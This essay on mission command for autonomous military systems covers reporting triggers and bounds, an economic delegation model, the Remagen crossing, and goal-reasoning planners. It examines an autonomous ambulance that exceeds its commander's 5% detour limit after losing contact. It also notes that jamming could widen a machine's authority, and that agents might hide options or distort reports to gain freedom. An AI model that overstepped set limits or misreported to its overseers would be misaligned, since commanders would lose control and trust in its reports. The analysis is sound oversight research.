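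A larger problem is that both columns give a single answer for "machines", as if the Harpy and a planning agent were the same kind of subordinate. On disciplined initiative, the answer for the Harpy is no. For a planning agent, it might be yes when the agent is choosing roads for supply trucks and no when it is choosing what to bomb. NATO tells commanders to match a subordinate's freedom to that person's ability, and the sensible equivalent for machines is to rate each one separately for each task and each kind of discretion.

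### The casualty evacuation again

Permission to exceed a limit is the hardest kind of discretion to grant, and the ambulance vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story exceeds its limit without permission. Its orders were to "notify me with a recommendation" for any change of route that added more than 5% to the travel time.

Nobody could object to the 2–3% delay caused by the vehicle slowing down in the dust, because the order let it choose its speed and the delay was small.

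The 7% detour round the fallen tree is harder to judge. In the message that failed to get through, the vehicle had reported the detour and that the casualty was stable. It then reported in a second message that it was acting immediately to save time, and set off. The commander approved the detour when the vehicle was partway round, noting that it had exceeded its risk threshold to serve the larger intent. Hepworth and colleagues call this mission command, similar to what one would expect from a human team.

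It was arguably a breach. They call the 5% the commander's "allowable limit", and they describe the vehicle as relaxing her constraints once it lost contact. A limit that lapses when the radio fails works only while the commander is in contact, when she could stop the vehicle herself. She needs the limit most when she can't be reached. An enemy could also give the vehicle more freedom whenever it suited him by jamming the radio.

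The commander had put concealment ahead of speed, and the casualty was stable. On an hour's drive, the limit allowed a three-minute detour, and this one took a little over four. The vehicle could also have waited briefly under the trees or backed up to the last place where it had a signal. It did not know why the commander chose 5%. She may have picked a round number, or another unit may have been planning to shell the side track at a quarter past.

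Her approval afterwards shows that she could accept the detour, but not that she had authorised it. By then, turning back might have been worse than going on, and a commander in that position will approve almost anything that hasn't already gone wrong.

The vehicle can be defended on the wording of its order, since "Notify me with a recommendation" asks for a report and does not tell it to wait for an answer. The vehicle tried to report, then did roughly what the US Army wants from a captain with a dead radio. Sitting behind a tree while its passenger died would have been far worse. The wording alone probably favours the vehicle, but the paper's description of that wording counts against it. The fault lies in the order, which did not specify whether the vehicle should stop at 5% or only report. Because the commander had not settled this, an observer who saw only the vehicle's track could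 not tell whether it had shown initiative or disobeyed.

An order like this one would have drawn it:

> If a detour will add more than 5% to the journey, ask me. If I don't answer within two minutes, take it, as long as you stay under cover and the whole journey runs no more than 15% late. If it would run later than that, stop under cover and keep calling. If the casualty gets worse, take the fastest covered route whatever the delay, and tell me when you can.

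Those words would let the vehicle take the 7% detour after two minutes of silence. A stricter commander could write, "Never add more than 5% without my word. If you can't reach me, go back to where you last could." The same detour would then violate the order. Either order is better than one that leaves unclear whether the vehicle may take the detour without a reply.

### Bounds and reporting triggers

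The rewritten order distinguishes bounds from reporting triggers, which the original treated as one. Bounds are the limits of place, time, target, risk and deviation within which a system may decide for itself. A reporting trigger only requires the system to inform or consult its commander. Its 5% figure is a trigger and its 15% figure is a bound. The gap between them gives the commander a chance to intervene before the vehicle reaches the limit of its authority, and leaves the vehicle a lawful course of action if she does not respond.

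The 5% bound in the original order also applied only to changes of route, so time lost to dust did not count towards it. If the 7% came on top of that delay, the casualty would arrive 9–10% late. The bound also applied to each change separately, so a vehicle that took a 4% detour round each of three obstacles would arrive 12% late without having to notify anyone. The bound in the rewritten order therefore covers the whole journey.

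A bound on risk needs the same treatment. If each of a patrol's ten legs carries a 2% chance of detection, the chance over the whole patrol is about 18%, and a commander who approved "2%" may not have meant to accept that. Bounds should also expire. A permission to fire on anything that crosses the river before noon is safe only if the machine's clock still matches the commander's plan at noon.

Too many reporting triggers can overload a commander. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and reporting triggers are a form of event-triggered monitoring, which takes the least attention. Even so, if forty vehicles each consult their commander three times an hour, she gets a question every thirty seconds and will soon approve them without reading. Management researchers use the term span of control for the number of subordinates one person can oversee,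 and Tomašev and colleagues argue that designers must find the equivalent number for AI agents, allowing for fatigue and error.

Commanders can reduce their load by having the machine inform them at most triggers and consult them at only a few. The dust called for a message that the commander could read later. The machine should consult the commander before making a choice it can't undo, and if no answer comes, it would normally hold off by default.

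Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to raise questions that no preset condition covers. They borrow a term from studies of human organisations, "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In their account, current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't break a hard rule. They want an agent to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its setting and stop to check. This would be a useful trigger for a planning agent, but it depends on the agent's own judgement, so a commander can't test it as she can test a preset condition such as "more than 5% late".

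### A model of bounded freedom

Economists have a standard model for how wide the bounds on discretion should be. A principal, here the commander, must decide how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than she does but is biased in one direction.

Suppose enemy boats are gathering somewhere along a stretch of river, and the commander must decide how far downstream to send a drone. The near end of the stretch is 0 and the far end is 1, and the right distance is equally likely to be anywhere between them. The commander doesn't know the right distance. The drone's software can detect it, but always sends the drone too far by an amount *b*, the bias. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*, the average loss is *m*²/3.

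If the commander gives a fixed order, the best single guess is the middle, 0.5. The right distance can be up to 0.5 away on either side, with every error equally likely. The average loss is 0.5²/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

**Free delegation.** The drone always misses by *b*, so the loss is always *b*².

**Delegation with a cap.** The commander lets the drone choose any distance up to 1 − *b*. There are two cases to add up.

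1. If the right distance is below 1 − 2*b*, the drone's choice is below the cap. It overshoots by *b* as usual and loses *b*². This happens in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases.
2. If the right distance is above 1 − 2*b*, the cap stops the drone at 1 − *b*. That is exactly the middle of the remaining range, so the error lies anywhere between 0 and *b*, and the average loss is *b*²/3. This happens in a share 2*b* of cases.
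3. The total is (1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3, which comes to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The best cap is 1 − *b* because the cap acts like a fixed order whenever it stops the drone. The best fixed order is the average of the right distances in those cases, and 1 − *b* is the only cap that equals that average.

| Bias *b* | Fixed order | Free delegation | Cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
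| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the drone's bias is small, full discretion does much better than a fixed order, and adding a cap helps little. At a bias of 0.3, full discretion does slightly worse than a fixed order that ignores what the drone sees, but a capped drone still does much better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to the middle of the range and the drone hits it every time, so the cap amounts to a fixed order.

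Jain and Roy (2026) prove in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that no other deterministic rule beats the cap in this setting. They credit the result to work that Bengt Holmström began in 1977. The result supports bounded discretion fairly strongly, because for any bias between 0 and 0.5, freedom up to some limit beats both no freedom and full freedom.

The commander might instead keep the decision and ask only for a report. A human subordinate who wants to go further will exaggerate, so the commander learns to discount what she hears, and only coarse messages such as "near" or "far" remain believable. By Jain and Roy's formula, the loss at a bias of 0.1 is about 0.031, three times the loss from free delegation. At 0.3, she learns nothing from the reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better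 by delegating the decision than by asking for advice, if the conflict is not too large compared with her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off.

That last finding seems to count against requiring human approval only when a subordinate distorts his reports. Engineers can often build a machine that reports exactly what its sensors measured. A commander with such a report could choose the right distance herself and lose only time. The case for delegating to a machine therefore rests mostly on slow communication links and busy commanders, and less on the strategic behaviour that concerns economists. That case would change if machines learned to distort their reports to get a plan approved.

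### What the model leaves out

The commander in the model knows the bias. In a machine, a known bias is a calibration error that an engineer would subtract, so the bias that remains in the field is one nobody has found. A wrong guess about its size does fairly little harm when the commander sets a cap. Suppose she believes the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias is really 0.3. She loses 0.063, against 0.054 with the right cap, and still does better than with a fixed order. If she instead sets a cap of 0.7 when the bias is 0.1, she loses 0.015, which is somewhat worse than having no cap.

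Being wrong about the direction of the machine's bias is more serious. A cap does nothing about a drone that stops short, so a commander who can't tell whether the machine will do too much or too little needs both an upper and a lower limit. According to Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, Alonso, Gan and Hu studied agents whose preferences the principal doesn't know, and showed that an unbroken range of permitted actions is best among the rules they considered.

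The commander also may not know how often each situation arises, and Jia shows that this can overturn the case for a cap. Suppose the right distance is either 0.4 or 0.9, with even odds, and the bias is 0.1. The commander permits only those two distances. When 0.4 is right, the bias shifts the drone's target to 0.5, but 0.4 is the closer option, so the drone takes it. When 0.9 is right, the target shifts to 1 and the drone takes 0.9. It is correct every time, while the best cap loses 0.005. A short menu, like the ambulance vehicle's three routes, can beat a range when the commander knows roughly which cases to expect.

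Jia proves that a commander who knows only the average right distance, and wants to guard against the worst pattern that fits it, should draw the cap by lot. This is because any fixed cap does badly against some pattern. The adversary in the proof is a mathematical device, but a real enemy who learns that the drones never search past 0.9 will put his boats at 0.95. The commander would have to tell neighbouring units the result of each draw so that they could plan around it.

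*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't reliably know how likely different situations are, and arrives at a rule that soldiers would recognise. The agent takes a default action until the situation departs far enough from it, and beyond that threshold chooses from a bounded range of actions.

Squared error is a poor measure of irreversible harm. It makes an error of 0.3 nine times as bad as an error of 0.1, and it lets many small gains offset one large loss. Suppose that beyond 0.8 the drone would cross into a neutral country and might widen the war. Good results on other mornings would not make up for that, so the cap should be 0.8 whatever the formula gives. With a bias of 0.1, this raises the average squared error from 0.0087 to 0.010. The increase is small here, as it often will be when the forbidden region lies at the edge of what the machine would do anyway,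 but it is much larger when the enemy has put its boats across the border.

The model's last omission, and the one that matters most for mission command, is that the commander may not know every possible action. In the model, all actions lie between 0 and 1 and she knows the whole range, but a real commander can't set a bound on something she hasn't thought of. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, studied an agent who knows of options that the principal doesn't. They found conditions under which the agent does best by keeping the principal ignorant of some of those options, because the principal then grants more freedom. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) summarises a related result by Lei and Zhao, in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects. On this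 account, a commander who has thought of little that could go wrong is likely to grant more discretion.

A planning agent can have this effect without scheming, because a commander who is shown only three of four routes will choose among those three. Auster and Pavoni also found that renegotiation is a partial remedy. If the agent can return with a proposal, the principal can accept actions she could not have described at the start, and both sides end up better off. The military equivalent is to require the machine to refer its plan to the commander whenever the best plan it finds uses something outside its orders. This requires a working radio link and a commander who has time to respond.

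### Moving control with the situation

In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that the bounds on discretion should move rather than stay where the commander put them. Hill taught at the US Army War College and Niemi was an army colonel, and they complain that the Army treats delegation as the right answer by default. They propose "flexive command", in which each decision goes to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time. That might be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it.

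One proposal is that commanders consider how fast decisions come and whether anyone can slow them down, how complex the problems are, how hard it is to communicate, and what a failure would mean politically. High strategic stakes favor central control, as in the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when a captain's mistake might have started a nuclear war. Hard technical problems also favor it, because headquarters can put more people on them. Fast decisions, poor communications, many simultaneous operations, and local details that don't get reported all favor delegation.

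The delegation model gives this some support. A commander loses by giving a fixed order because she is uncertain, and technology can reduce that uncertainty. If live video lets her place the right distance within a fifth of the river, then at a bias of 0.1 her own order does at least as well as giving the drone any amount of freedom. On a foggy morning without video, the same drone should have almost complete freedom. However, the model ignores the limits on her time, and a commander with forty video feeds does not really understand forty situations. Hill and Niemi distinguish awareness of what is happening from understanding of why, and they admit that better sensors supply only awareness. Senior officers watching a clear picture may mistake that awareness for understanding.

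They claim that automating front-line units will move meaningful control up the hierarchy. They expect automation to arrive first at the lowest levels, in groups of robots that coordinate at machine speed. A local officer could not take in information fast enough to intervene, and intervening might break the coordination. They compare this with seventeenth-century musket drill, which depended on everyone firing together and left junior officers little room to improvise.

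The local officer can't steer the robots during the fight, and neither can a distant headquarters, which is no faster. Headquarters can, however, take over command in the strict sense, which is setting intent and bounds beforehand. A fair reason to let it do so is that one set of bounds may govern hundreds of identical machines, all of which would repeat any mistake in it. But the local officer may know that families are sheltering in the barn by the ferry. Headquarters could fix the outer bounds and let the local officer tighten them, much as NATO and American officers already narrow the orders they pass down.

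Hill and Niemi call their idea nascent and say it makes few simple prescriptions. Its factors often conflict. If a drone's radio is failing near a nuclear power's border, the border is a reason for tight control and the failing radio is a reason for loose control. Tomašev and colleagues face the same difficulty with software. They draw on contingency theory, the view in management research that no single structure suits every organisation, and conclude that oversight should change with the task. Rigid checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain conditions require people to step in as problems arise.

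Changing the degree of control during an operation confuses people and causes some resentment, but for machines a commander can write the changes down in advance, separately for each kind of discretion. Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command, in which people set intent and bounds instead of supervising each act. Their proposal needs such advance rules because their vehicle currently widens its own authority when it loses contact. An order could give an ambulance vehicle more latitude over route and timing when its link is lost, because mistakes there usually do little harm and a stopped ambulance can't evacuate casualties. For an armed drone, the order would leave the list of permitted targets unchanged when the link is lost, or narrow it to those firing on friendly troops. An enemy therefore couldn't widen the drone's choice of targets by jamming it.

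## What a goal-pursuing system does with an unforeseen opportunity

Bounds and reporting triggers cover only situations that somebody imagined. An unforeseen opportunity is a chance to serve the commander's purpose that neither the planners nor the system's designers anticipated. An American general had such an opportunity at a railway bridge over the Rhine in March 1945, and his response is a useful standard for judging what machines do in similar situations.

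### The bridge at Remagen

The American First Army was closing on the Rhine, the last major obstacle before the German interior. General Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, planned to cross in force in the north and make smaller crossings later. The small town of Remagen was the worst place in the First Army's sector to cross. *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes rugged hills with few roads, where the river runs through what is close to a gorge.

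The orders reflected this. On 6 March the 9th Armored Division was told to direct its main effort toward the Ahr, a tributary that joins the Rhine just south of Remagen. It was also told to "cut by fire" the Ludendorff railway bridge at Remagen, which meant shelling the Germans retreating across it. The gunners could use only air-burst shells, which spare the structure. Neither the division's field order nor that of Combat Command B, the brigade-sized force heading for the town, mentioned capturing the bridge.

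However, General Millikin, the corps commander, had told the division commander, General Leonard, by telephone that if he happened to get the bridge "your name will go down in glory". Leonard passed the possibility on orally to Brigadier General Hoge, who led Combat Command B. Time magazine reported that Leonard went further and gave an open order to try for a crossing if his troops reached the river. If so, Hoge had more permission than the field orders show.

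Shortly before one o'clock on 7 March, Lieutenant Burrows came out of the woods above Remagen and saw the bridge still standing. He fetched his company commander, who called Colonel Engeman, the commander of the task force. All three wanted artillery fire on the bridge at once, much as the order said. The gunners declined because of a mistaken report that American troops were too close. Then Hoge's operations officer arrived and sent for Hoge, who was following the other column, which had the main task.

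Hoge thought he would probably lose a platoon if the Germans blew up the bridge while his men were on it, and might lose a battalion if they waited until his men were across. He told Engeman to get to the bridge as soon as possible, and the infantry reached it at around four.

After an American bomb set off the charges on a bridge at Cologne too early, the German high command required a written order before anyone blew up a Rhine bridge. This rule slowed the Germans at Remagen, where one officer insisted on waiting while a lieutenant wrote down the order's time and wording. When the engineer turned the key, nothing happened. A sergeant ran out and lit an emergency charge by hand. The bridge rose and settled back with holes in its planking, and the Americans ran across.

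Meanwhile Hoge had received word to send as much of his force as he could to the Ahr. Reinforcing the Rhine crossing meant acting against an order still in effect. He hesitated briefly, then sent the rest of the infantry battalion over the Rhine and went to see Leonard, who backed him and proposed to "put it up to Corps" afterwards. The corps chief of staff approved before reaching Millikin. The First Army's commander, General Hodges, sent engineers and boats before asking his own superior, General Bradley.

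Only the planners had doubts. General Bull, Eisenhower's operations chief, remarked that a crossing at Remagen led nowhere and would draw forces from the main effort in the north. Eisenhower told Bradley to send at least five divisions anyway, and almost 8,000 men crossed in the first 24 hours.

### How planning software describes a mission

A machine in Hoge's place would start from a description of its mission. *Extending planning knowledge using ontologies for goal opportunities* (Babli, Onaindia and Marzal, 2019) sets out a standard six-part form for this description. Its example is a tourist spending a day in Valencia, and the right-hand side of the table applies the same form to an armoured column.

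| Part | Tourist in Valencia | Machine in Hoge's place |
|---|---|---|
| Object types | Attraction, restaurant, hotel | Bridge, road, town, unit |
| Facts it can represent | A place is open, the tourist is at a place | A bridge is intact, a unit is at a place |
| Actions | Move, visit, eat | Move, attack, shell, cross |
| Known objects | The cathedral, the hotel | The bridge at Sinzig, the road to it |
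| Current state | The tourist is at the hotel | The column is eight miles from the Rhine |
| Goals | Have visited the cathedral | Be across the Ahr |

The first three parts describe a kind of world, and the last three describe a particular mission in it. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where all the goals are true. If several sequences work, it picks the best by some measure, such as time or losses.

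The software then monitors the plan by predicting the state of the world after each action and comparing the prediction with sensor data. The differences form a discrepancy set. Some are failures that the software has to plan around, such as a cathedral that is unexpectedly closed. Babli and colleagues are interested in the harmless differences, which may be opportunities to achieve more.

Their test for an opportunity has two conditions. Call the original goals *G* and a possible new goal *g*.

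1. The planner can find a plan that achieves everything in *G* and also *g*.
2. That plan is better than the old one by the planner's own measure.

In the example, the tourist sets out to see five attractions and eat at one restaurant. After the first stop, news arrives that the Plaza de la Virgen is open. The planner finds a route that includes the square and everything on the original list, so visiting the square becomes a goal. The same happens later with a jazz bar. By the end of the day, the tourist has seen seven attractions, eaten, and returned to the hotel.

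Both conditions are harmless on a holiday, but they cause trouble at Remagen.

### Three grades of novelty

The mildest surprise is a new object of a known type. A machine that has "bridge" among its types finds a bridge that is not on its map, adds it to the list and plans as before. According to Babli and colleagues, a 2017 system for underwater vehicles by Cashmore, Fox and others could give itself goals involving objects absent from its model, provided that the designers had defined their type. *Opportunistic (Re)planning for Long-Term Deep-Ocean Inspection* (Tosello, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) describes an underwater vehicle that replans without human help when new inspection points turn up. The oil and gas industry has deployed it on a field in Norway.

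An object of a new type is harder to handle. The machine has the type "bridge" but not "ferry", or in Valencia "attraction" but not "square". Babli and colleagues' software looks up the new type in ontologies, formal lists of kinds and relations, that other people have published online. It selects the ontologies closest to its own subject and finds "square" in one of them, under the heading "must see". That heading matches its own "attraction", so it classifies squares as a kind of attraction. It then downloads the data the planner needs, such as walking times.

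The software then proposes a new goal only if the discovered object's type, or a sibling of that type, already appears in one of its goals. The tourist wanted to see attractions, so a square qualifies. By the same rule, a machine with orders to take a bridge would propose taking a ferry if its ontology classed both as crossings. The demonstration covered one simulated day in one city and used news items that the researchers chose, so it shows that the method can work but provides little evidence of how often it would.

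The hardest kind of opportunity to handle is one whose value isn't captured by the system's goals. Suppose the tourist's long-lost brother is sitting on the cathedral steps. The software may well be able to represent a man at a location, but its goals give no value to meeting him. No plan scores higher for stopping to talk to him, so the tour goes on to the next church, and more knowledge of the world wouldn't change that.

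Attempts to make opportunistic planning efficient can make this worse. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) treats an opportunity as a fact that the current plan was going to bring about anyway. For example, if a robot has to collect two objects from two rooms and somebody hands it the second one early, it drops the steps for fetching that object, which cuts the remaining plan from five steps to two. The software repairs the plan this way instead of replanning after every surprise, and it directs the robot's perception to the facts that the plan depends on. When a new fact falls outside that set, the robot continues with its plan. That is sensible in a house full of irrelevant objects, but a military column planning to cross the Ahr would point its cameras at that river and could miss an opportunity elsewhere.

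### Goal-driven autonomy

Navy researchers had tackled changing goals earlier, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010), which presented an agent called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. In a four-step loop, ARTUE detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes, generates an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue first.

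The researchers tested ARTUE on three scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the US Navy uses to train officers for anti-submarine warfare. In the first, a submarine attacks without warning while a ship is identifying nearby vessels, and the agent should add the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In the second, a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm begins and another vessel starts to sink, so the agent should seek shelter and rescue the crew. In the third, the agent is hunting a submarine that lays mines, which the agent has to sweep. ARTUE performed well, and its performance fell when the researchers removed any of its components. In a follow-up covering two strategy simulations, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, ARTUE also beat a planner that made its whole plan in advance.

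Although the storm was unexpected, ARTUE formed the goal of seeking shelter because an expert had already written a rule that storms call for shelter, along with a number for how important shelter is. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) acknowledged in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* that ARTUE could not respond to situations for which it had no such hand-written knowledge.

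The researchers built a version that learns its rules by asking an expert which goal to pursue, and trained it 30 times on each of two scenarios, with a program standing in for the expert. It reached 90% of optimal performance after 5 trials of the submarine hunt and 15 of the storm, and asked an average of 26.9 questions in the first and 11.2 in the second. When the expert never criticised its choices, it sometimes failed catastrophically, because nothing corrected an early wrong assumption. In one of their examples, the reverse of Remagen on a small scale, the agent has learned to go back to carrying cargo once a storm is over, so it sails past a ship that is asking for help. The expert has to tell it afterwards that helping was the better goal.

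In *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues applied the approach to uncrewed aircraft in an air combat simulator where missiles have a range of about 50 kilometres.

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, doubt that a machine needs a separate part for choosing goals. ARTUE performed worse without its goal-choosing part, but they point out that an engine also stops when you remove its carburettor, and other engines work without one. In their simulation, a warship had to protect four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. Its only goal was to keep its total penalty low. Each move added 1 point to the penalty. A hit on a cargo ship added 20 and its loss 80, while a hit on the warship added 10 and its loss 40.

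Before each move, the planner generated 30 arrangements of submarines that fitted its observations so far. It planned five moves ahead in each and chose the move with the best average result. Over 200 random worlds, it did better than fixed patrols and a ship that rushed to whichever vessel had been attacked, and worse only than a version that could see the submarines. It also began patrolling without being told to.

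This is the best evidence among these experiments for giving a machine the purpose as well as the task. McKenney and Ruml assigned value to the cargo ships and let the planner work out the tasks, and it found one they had not given it. But five numbers specified all of its goals. The planner will not rescue people from sinking ships until someone adds that goal, which McKenney and Ruml suggest for later work.

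### Remagen as a planning problem

Suppose two machines are on the hill above the town. The first has the goals in the table plus the goal of keeping losses low. The second has those goals too, along with the higher commander's purpose of getting across the Rhine and into Germany.

Neither would find an opportunity under the definition from Valencia, because Babli and colleagues' software looks for facts about objects missing from its list. The Ludendorff Bridge was on every map, and only its condition was unexpected. Letting the test include unexpected facts about known objects would easily fix this.

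With that change, the first machine detects that the bridge is intact. It might even propose taking it, because the bridge resembles the ones over the Ahr that it has been told to take. Whether it adopts the goal depends on the planner's measure. Suppose the Americans have a 50% chance of taking the bridge and holding it. There is a 30% chance that the Germans blow it up under a platoon of 40 men, and a 20% chance that they do so behind a battalion of 800. Leaving out losses in the fighting itself, the average cost is

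0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 800 = 172 men.

The first machine assigns no value to being across the Rhine, so by its scoring a crossing would lose 172 men and gain nothing. It shells the retreating Germans, as ordered, and drives south.

For the second machine, a crossing has some value *V*, also measured in men. Taking the bridge is worthwhile if half of *V* is more than 172, so *V* must be above 344. Somebody has to give the machine *V* or a way to calculate it. The official history doesn't provide a value. Its account of Hoge's reasoning lists the platoon and the battalion and then stops at "On the other hand", because every reader can fill in the rest.

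The rule that a new goal must fit with all the old ones is a bigger obstacle. Hoge had orders to send his spare strength to the Ahr, and he could not send the same battalion to both rivers. By the formal test, the Rhine crossing stopped being an opportunity when that order arrived. Only someone willing to drop an old goal for a better one could still treat it as an opportunity, and Hodges did so that evening when he relieved the corps of its drive across the Ahr.

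Some planners can do this. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for underwater vehicles that spend long periods out of contact. When a new goal appears, the system checks whether it conflicts with the existing goals and can select a compatible set. Such a system could give up the Ahr for the Rhine, but someone must already have specified which matters more and that the machine may give up an order at all.

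It is also unclear whose purpose the second machine should hold. The US Army wants soldiers two levels down to know the commander's intent. Millikin's corps was two levels above Hoge, and its main effort was the Ahr. One level higher, the First Army was supposed to guard its bank of the Rhine and clear out any remaining Germans there. A machine given those written purposes would have had little basis for valuing a bridge at Remagen. Eisenhower's plan did call for crossing the Rhine, but mainly somewhere else, and Bull was reading it correctly when he objected. Hoge acted on the more general understanding that the Allies had to cross the river to finish the war and would be glad of a bridge. Millikin came closest to saying so, in his remark on the telephone.

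So the purpose a machine needs may come from several levels up the chain of command, and may never have been in an order. The machine also needs to be told when that purpose changes. By 9 March Eisenhower was less enthusiastic about the crossing, since he had few reserves to spare from the north. Bradley limited the advance from the bridgehead to a thousand yards a day, and the limits stayed in place for more than a fortnight. A machine that had correctly put a high value on the crossing on Wednesday, and received no update, would have been pushing too hard by Friday.

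### Planners built on language models

Most of this machinery is now obsolete. A current language model can identify a ferry and its uses without searching through ontologies, so it can handle the second grade of novelty directly, and the third grade is much less severe. Given the corps order, a map and a transcript of Millikin's call, a current model would very likely flag an intact Rhine bridge as important, even if no goal mentioned it. It would do so because, like Hoge, it has learned a great deal about rivers, armies and what generals want.

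Newer agent designs also address a practical difficulty in older ones, which is deciding when to reconsider goals. A planner that reconsiders after every surprise gets nothing done, but if it never reconsiders, it misses opportunities such as the bridge. Some recent designs use a learned world model to predict where a proposed action would lead, and a separate learned component to decide when to stop and plan, and how deeply.

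The new difficulty is an excess of opportunities. On its way to Remagen, Engeman's column passed groups of Germans looking for someone to surrender to. If it had stopped for each group and searched every abandoned truck for maps, it might never have reached the river. A model that can identify a possible use for almost anything must also estimate how useful each thing is, which again requires the missing number. It also needs to detect bait. An enemy who learns that the machines always take intact bridges will leave one standing and mine it. Hoge considered the risk that the Germans would blow the bridge behind his men, and went ahead because he thought capturing it was worth the risk.

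In a design like CommandSwarm, where the model only writes the plan, nothing on the vehicle will recognise the bridge as an opportunity. Even with a model on board, a cautious designer may not want the vehicle to act on such an opportunity. A reasonable rule for a robot in a situation it was not built for is to avoid harm and return to its original task when it can. At Remagen, a vehicle following that rule would pass up the bridge and continue towards the Ahr.

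A proper test would hide both something valuable that no goal mentions and some bait, then count how often the system takes each. None of the experiments above did this. In most of them, the researchers wrote both the surprise and the goal for responding to it. Some theorists think no machine could pass. Their claim is about judgement in general, and the planning literature doesn't settle it.

### Learned policies

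Many machines use a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions without explicit planning. Before training, its designers fix a list of possible actions and a reward, which is a score for each outcome. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

Such a policy has the same limit as the planner, but the limit is harder to fix. If the designers rewarded crossing the Ahr and penalised losses, nothing in training made the policy more likely to cross the Rhine. It might cross anyway, because one bridge looks much like another, but then it would be just as likely to cross a bridge to an island. A commander who hears about the bridge can add a goal to the planner's list and get a new plan, but a simple policy has no such list and must be retrained to pursue a different goal. Designers can get round this by training a policy that takes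 an instruction as one of its inputs, though this helps only after somebody has noticed the bridge and sent the instruction.

Learned policies often surprise their designers by finding ways to earn the reward that nobody had thought of. A policy trained to cross rivers might discover that it can cross on a line of sunken barges. But it is still pursuing the same goal, and it can choose only from its listed actions, much as the drone in the delegation model could choose only a point along the river. If the list has no action for calling a superior about something odd, the policy can't even do what Lieutenant Burrows did.

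### What missed chances cost

The Germans could have destroyed the bridge at any point in the three hours between Burrows's first sight of it and the assault. The corps did not receive confirmed approval to exploit the crossing until a quarter to seven, well after the first men were over. That night a German party reached the bridge with explosives before American troops captured them. If the leading vehicles had driven on to the Ahr, the force could not have come back for the bridge the next day.

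It might also never have known what it had missed. The first machine's log would show a crossing of the Ahr, on time and with few losses, and any scoring system built on its goals would give it the top score. Testing will tend to remove reckless mistakes but not missed chances, because a vehicle that drives into a river gets an investigation and a software update, while one that drives past a bridge doesn't. Identical machines will miss the same chance everywhere along a front, where one human officer in ten might have taken it. An enemy who works out which objectives the machines pursue can leave everything else lightly guarded.

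A machine that sticks to its task has some advantages. Neighbouring units know where it will be, and nobody can lure it across a mined bridge. Most unplanned chances are also worth far less than Remagen, and even Remagen's value was disputed at the time. A missed chance will rarely matter much for a supply truck or an ambulance, but it matters a lot for scouts and the leading vehicles of an attack, because finding things nobody expected is a large part of their job.

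However, a scout can be useful without Hoge's judgement. Burrows, his company commander and Hoge's operations officer each saw something that looked important and fetched someone more senior, without deciding to cross the Rhine themselves. A machine could do the same if it were ordered to report any major object in an unexpected condition, whether or not the plan involved it. False alarms would take up some of the commander's attention, but losing a battalion would be worse.

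Without a radio link, the commander has to put a price on at least the largest chances beforehand:

> If you find a bridge over the Rhine intact, take it and hold it. The Ahr can wait. I will accept the loss of half your vehicles.

This covers only opportunities the commander has foreseen, but it would have been enough at Remagen. On 6 March the First Army's operations officer had ruled that troops should capture Rhine bridges wherever possible, but nobody included that ruling in Hoge's field order.

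## Whether machines lack the judgement that command requires

Theorists who think no machine could have made Hoge's decision at Remagen mostly point to the reasoning it took. His orders didn't mention capturing the bridge, and he had to work out from a few facts what the intact bridge meant. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning can't reason this way and that better versions won't either. Writers at the US Army War College have since taken up the argument and tried to support it with exercises.

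### Hunter and Bowen's argument

Logicians usually distinguish three kinds of inference, and the captain at the river uses all of them. By deduction, she concludes that a 60-tonne tank can't cross on a ferry that carries only 40 tonnes. By induction, she concludes from five foggy mornings that tomorrow will probably be foggy too. Abduction is inference to an explanation, often from a few odd clues. She notices that the cattle have gone from the field by the ferry, the track has fresh gravel, and nobody is fishing on a fine morning. Although she has never seen these things together before, she concludes that the enemy is about to cross.

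*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) breaks abduction into four steps. A person observes something surprising, thinks of one or more hypotheses, judges how plausible each one is, and selects the best.

Hunter and Bowen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. War demands decisions that rest on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of inference can stand in for the other.
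4. So AI will stay of limited use in command, both tactical and strategic, however much data or computing power engineers add.

They also think a commander needs more than abduction. They write that command takes several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one" (quoted in Barry and Wilcox, *Neocentaur*, 2025). A machine that had mastered abduction would still need to know when to use it.

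The biggest obstacle they identify is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain such problems. War is presumably no simpler. But human generals have no infallible procedure either, and people play Magic well without one. Undecidability rules out a machine that always finds the best move, but nobody expects that of human generals.

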